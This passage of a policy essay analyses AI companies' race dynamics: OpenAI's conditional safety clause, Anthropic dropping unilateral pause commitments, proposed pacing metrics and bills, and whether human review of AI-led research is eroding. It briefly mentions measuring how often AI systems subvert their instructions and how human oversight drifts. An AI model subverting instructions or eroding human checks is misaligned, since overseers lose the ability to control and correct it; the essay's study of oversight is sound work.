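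This is close to the early theory of program equilibrium, because OpenAI has published a rule that makes its behaviour depend on what others do, and its rivals can read the rule before they act. But a program runs exactly as written, whereas under the framework OpenAI decides whether the conditions hold and whether to respond at all. The clause also doesn't show that OpenAI has lowered any safeguard because of it.

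Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause if its safety measures could not keep up with its models, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe. *When AI builds itself* later added that a pause by one company would change who leads but would not create the wider deliberation that is missing. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

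In the firms' Prisoner's Dilemma, a firm that keeps its checks alone gets the worst payoff. Anthropic makes the stronger claim that the public would lose too. That may be true, but a company that cared only about profit would have the same reason to drop the promise, so we can't tell from the explanation which motive mattered more. In November, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement also accused the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

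How much a company gives up by pausing depends on how long a lead lasts. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) criticises governments that remove safety rules to win an AI race. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and argues that giving up lasting protections for such a brief advantage makes no sense. If he is right, a company that pauses for a few months gives up less than it fears. But past gaps are a poor guide if Anthropic is right that a lead could soon become permanent.

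Anthropic also keeps some discretion over the rules that remain. Its policy includes an early warning threshold for when AI greatly speeds up its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. This is the gap between a rule and its interpretation that Mahoney and Thelen describe. A company can weaken a threshold without changing it by being slow to conclude that it has been crossed.

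### Attempts to slow down together

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Pistillo and colleagues list 1,386 signatories. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that he did so midway through METR's study of how much faster his company had become.

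A company in a Prisoner's Dilemma would behave in the same way, even though it looks hypocritical. It would prefer that everyone slowed down but would keep going until they did. A company that wanted only to appear responsible might also behave like this, because it risks little by calling for an agreement that nobody expects.

Parties to a real negotiation need something to measure. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes three measures that Anthropic published five days after Amodei's essay: how much research AI leads, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic considers computing power one of the easiest inputs to verify.

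In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Under his proposal, each company would promise not to cross common limits on this and other measures until it had reached particular milestones in understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic and published the company's figures. But he warned that limits based on loss have drawbacks. Loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable.

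Verification is harder because competing companies have a reason to hide the information an agreement would need. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report to remove details that could help other developers go faster. In September, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leading companies committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. By December, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, Apollo had complained that OpenAI narrowed a four-month trial of such an arrangement, perhaps so much that the evaluators could not reach a firm conclusion. *When AI builds itself* adds that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly continued during a pause could take the lead.

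In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei turned to legislation. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and he would let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios (2026) reported in *AI leaders beg*. He meant that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. The charge fits compulsory assessments, which could be hardest on small companies, better than it fits a waiting period for much stronger models, which would mainly hold back the leaders. Anthropic itself raises a separate objection to slowdowns in general, which is that the least cautious developers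 might catch up. An American law would not bind developers abroad.

Congress had passed none of the main proposals by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three of them: the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Only the SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It is still a draft, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

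These bills address competition between companies more directly than the handover of work to AI within them. Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed laws mostly do not require companies to disclose how much of their review and decision-making they have given to AI. A law could therefore regulate how quickly new models appear while people continued to lose track of how those models were made.

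### Bargaining, drift or plain efficiency?

The talks about pace closely resemble the bargaining in the early models. A few companies have partly conflicting interests, each hides some of what it knows about its own progress, and none can easily prove that it will keep a promise. If they fail to agree, they keep racing, so the race is their disagreement point. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's conditional pause are recognisable strategies in such a game, and the race models include the temptation to relax them.

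Drift better describes what is happening to human review. Reviewing fifty transcripts a week covers a smaller share of the total as agents do more work, and employees start to rely on summaries because they can't read everything. This can happen without anyone negotiating with a rival or wanting less oversight. Critch's boards, by contrast, at least know that they are giving something up when they drop their check-ins.

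The two also affect each other. Without an agreement, each company has a reason to remove the human steps that slow it down. If its staff then lose the ability to do the work without AI, it becomes harder to slow down by relying on human researchers, and harder to agree to do so. Anthropic has been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, as one would expect from Catalini and colleagues' Missing Junior Loop. But a short-term change in hiring doesn't show that the company is running out of people who can check AI's work.

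Companies may also be handing over work because AI does it well. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic judged that Claude's code had become about as good as its engineers' code. Even a company with no competitors would want these gains, so a rising share of AI-written code is weak evidence of competitive erosion. The timing doesn't help much to separate the two explanations, because AI improved and competition grew over the same period.

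Other data could separate the explanations.

| What researchers could observe | If efficiency is the cause | If competition is the cause | If drift is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of planted flaws caught after a handover** | Stays the same or rises | May fall, and managers accept it | Falls before managers notice |
| **Internal records of the change** | Cite savings or better results | Cite rivals' speed or releases | Show no clear decision |
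| **Human checks after rivals verifiably slow down** | Little change | Some return | Little change until somebody measures the loss |

Companies already hold some of this information. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track how researchers spend their time, what share of the research budget goes to capital such as computing power, and how often AI systems subvert their instructions. These measures would be more useful if companies recorded them before and after each handover and all used the same definitions.

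Anthropic also expects its figures on AI-led research, oversight and computing power to shift if companies coordinate on the pace of development. If a coordinated slowdown began and AI's share of the work kept rising just as fast, competition would be a less convincing explanation for why companies are handing work to AI. A fall in that share would be harder to interpret, because the agreement might require companies to use fewer agents or put more people in charge of them.
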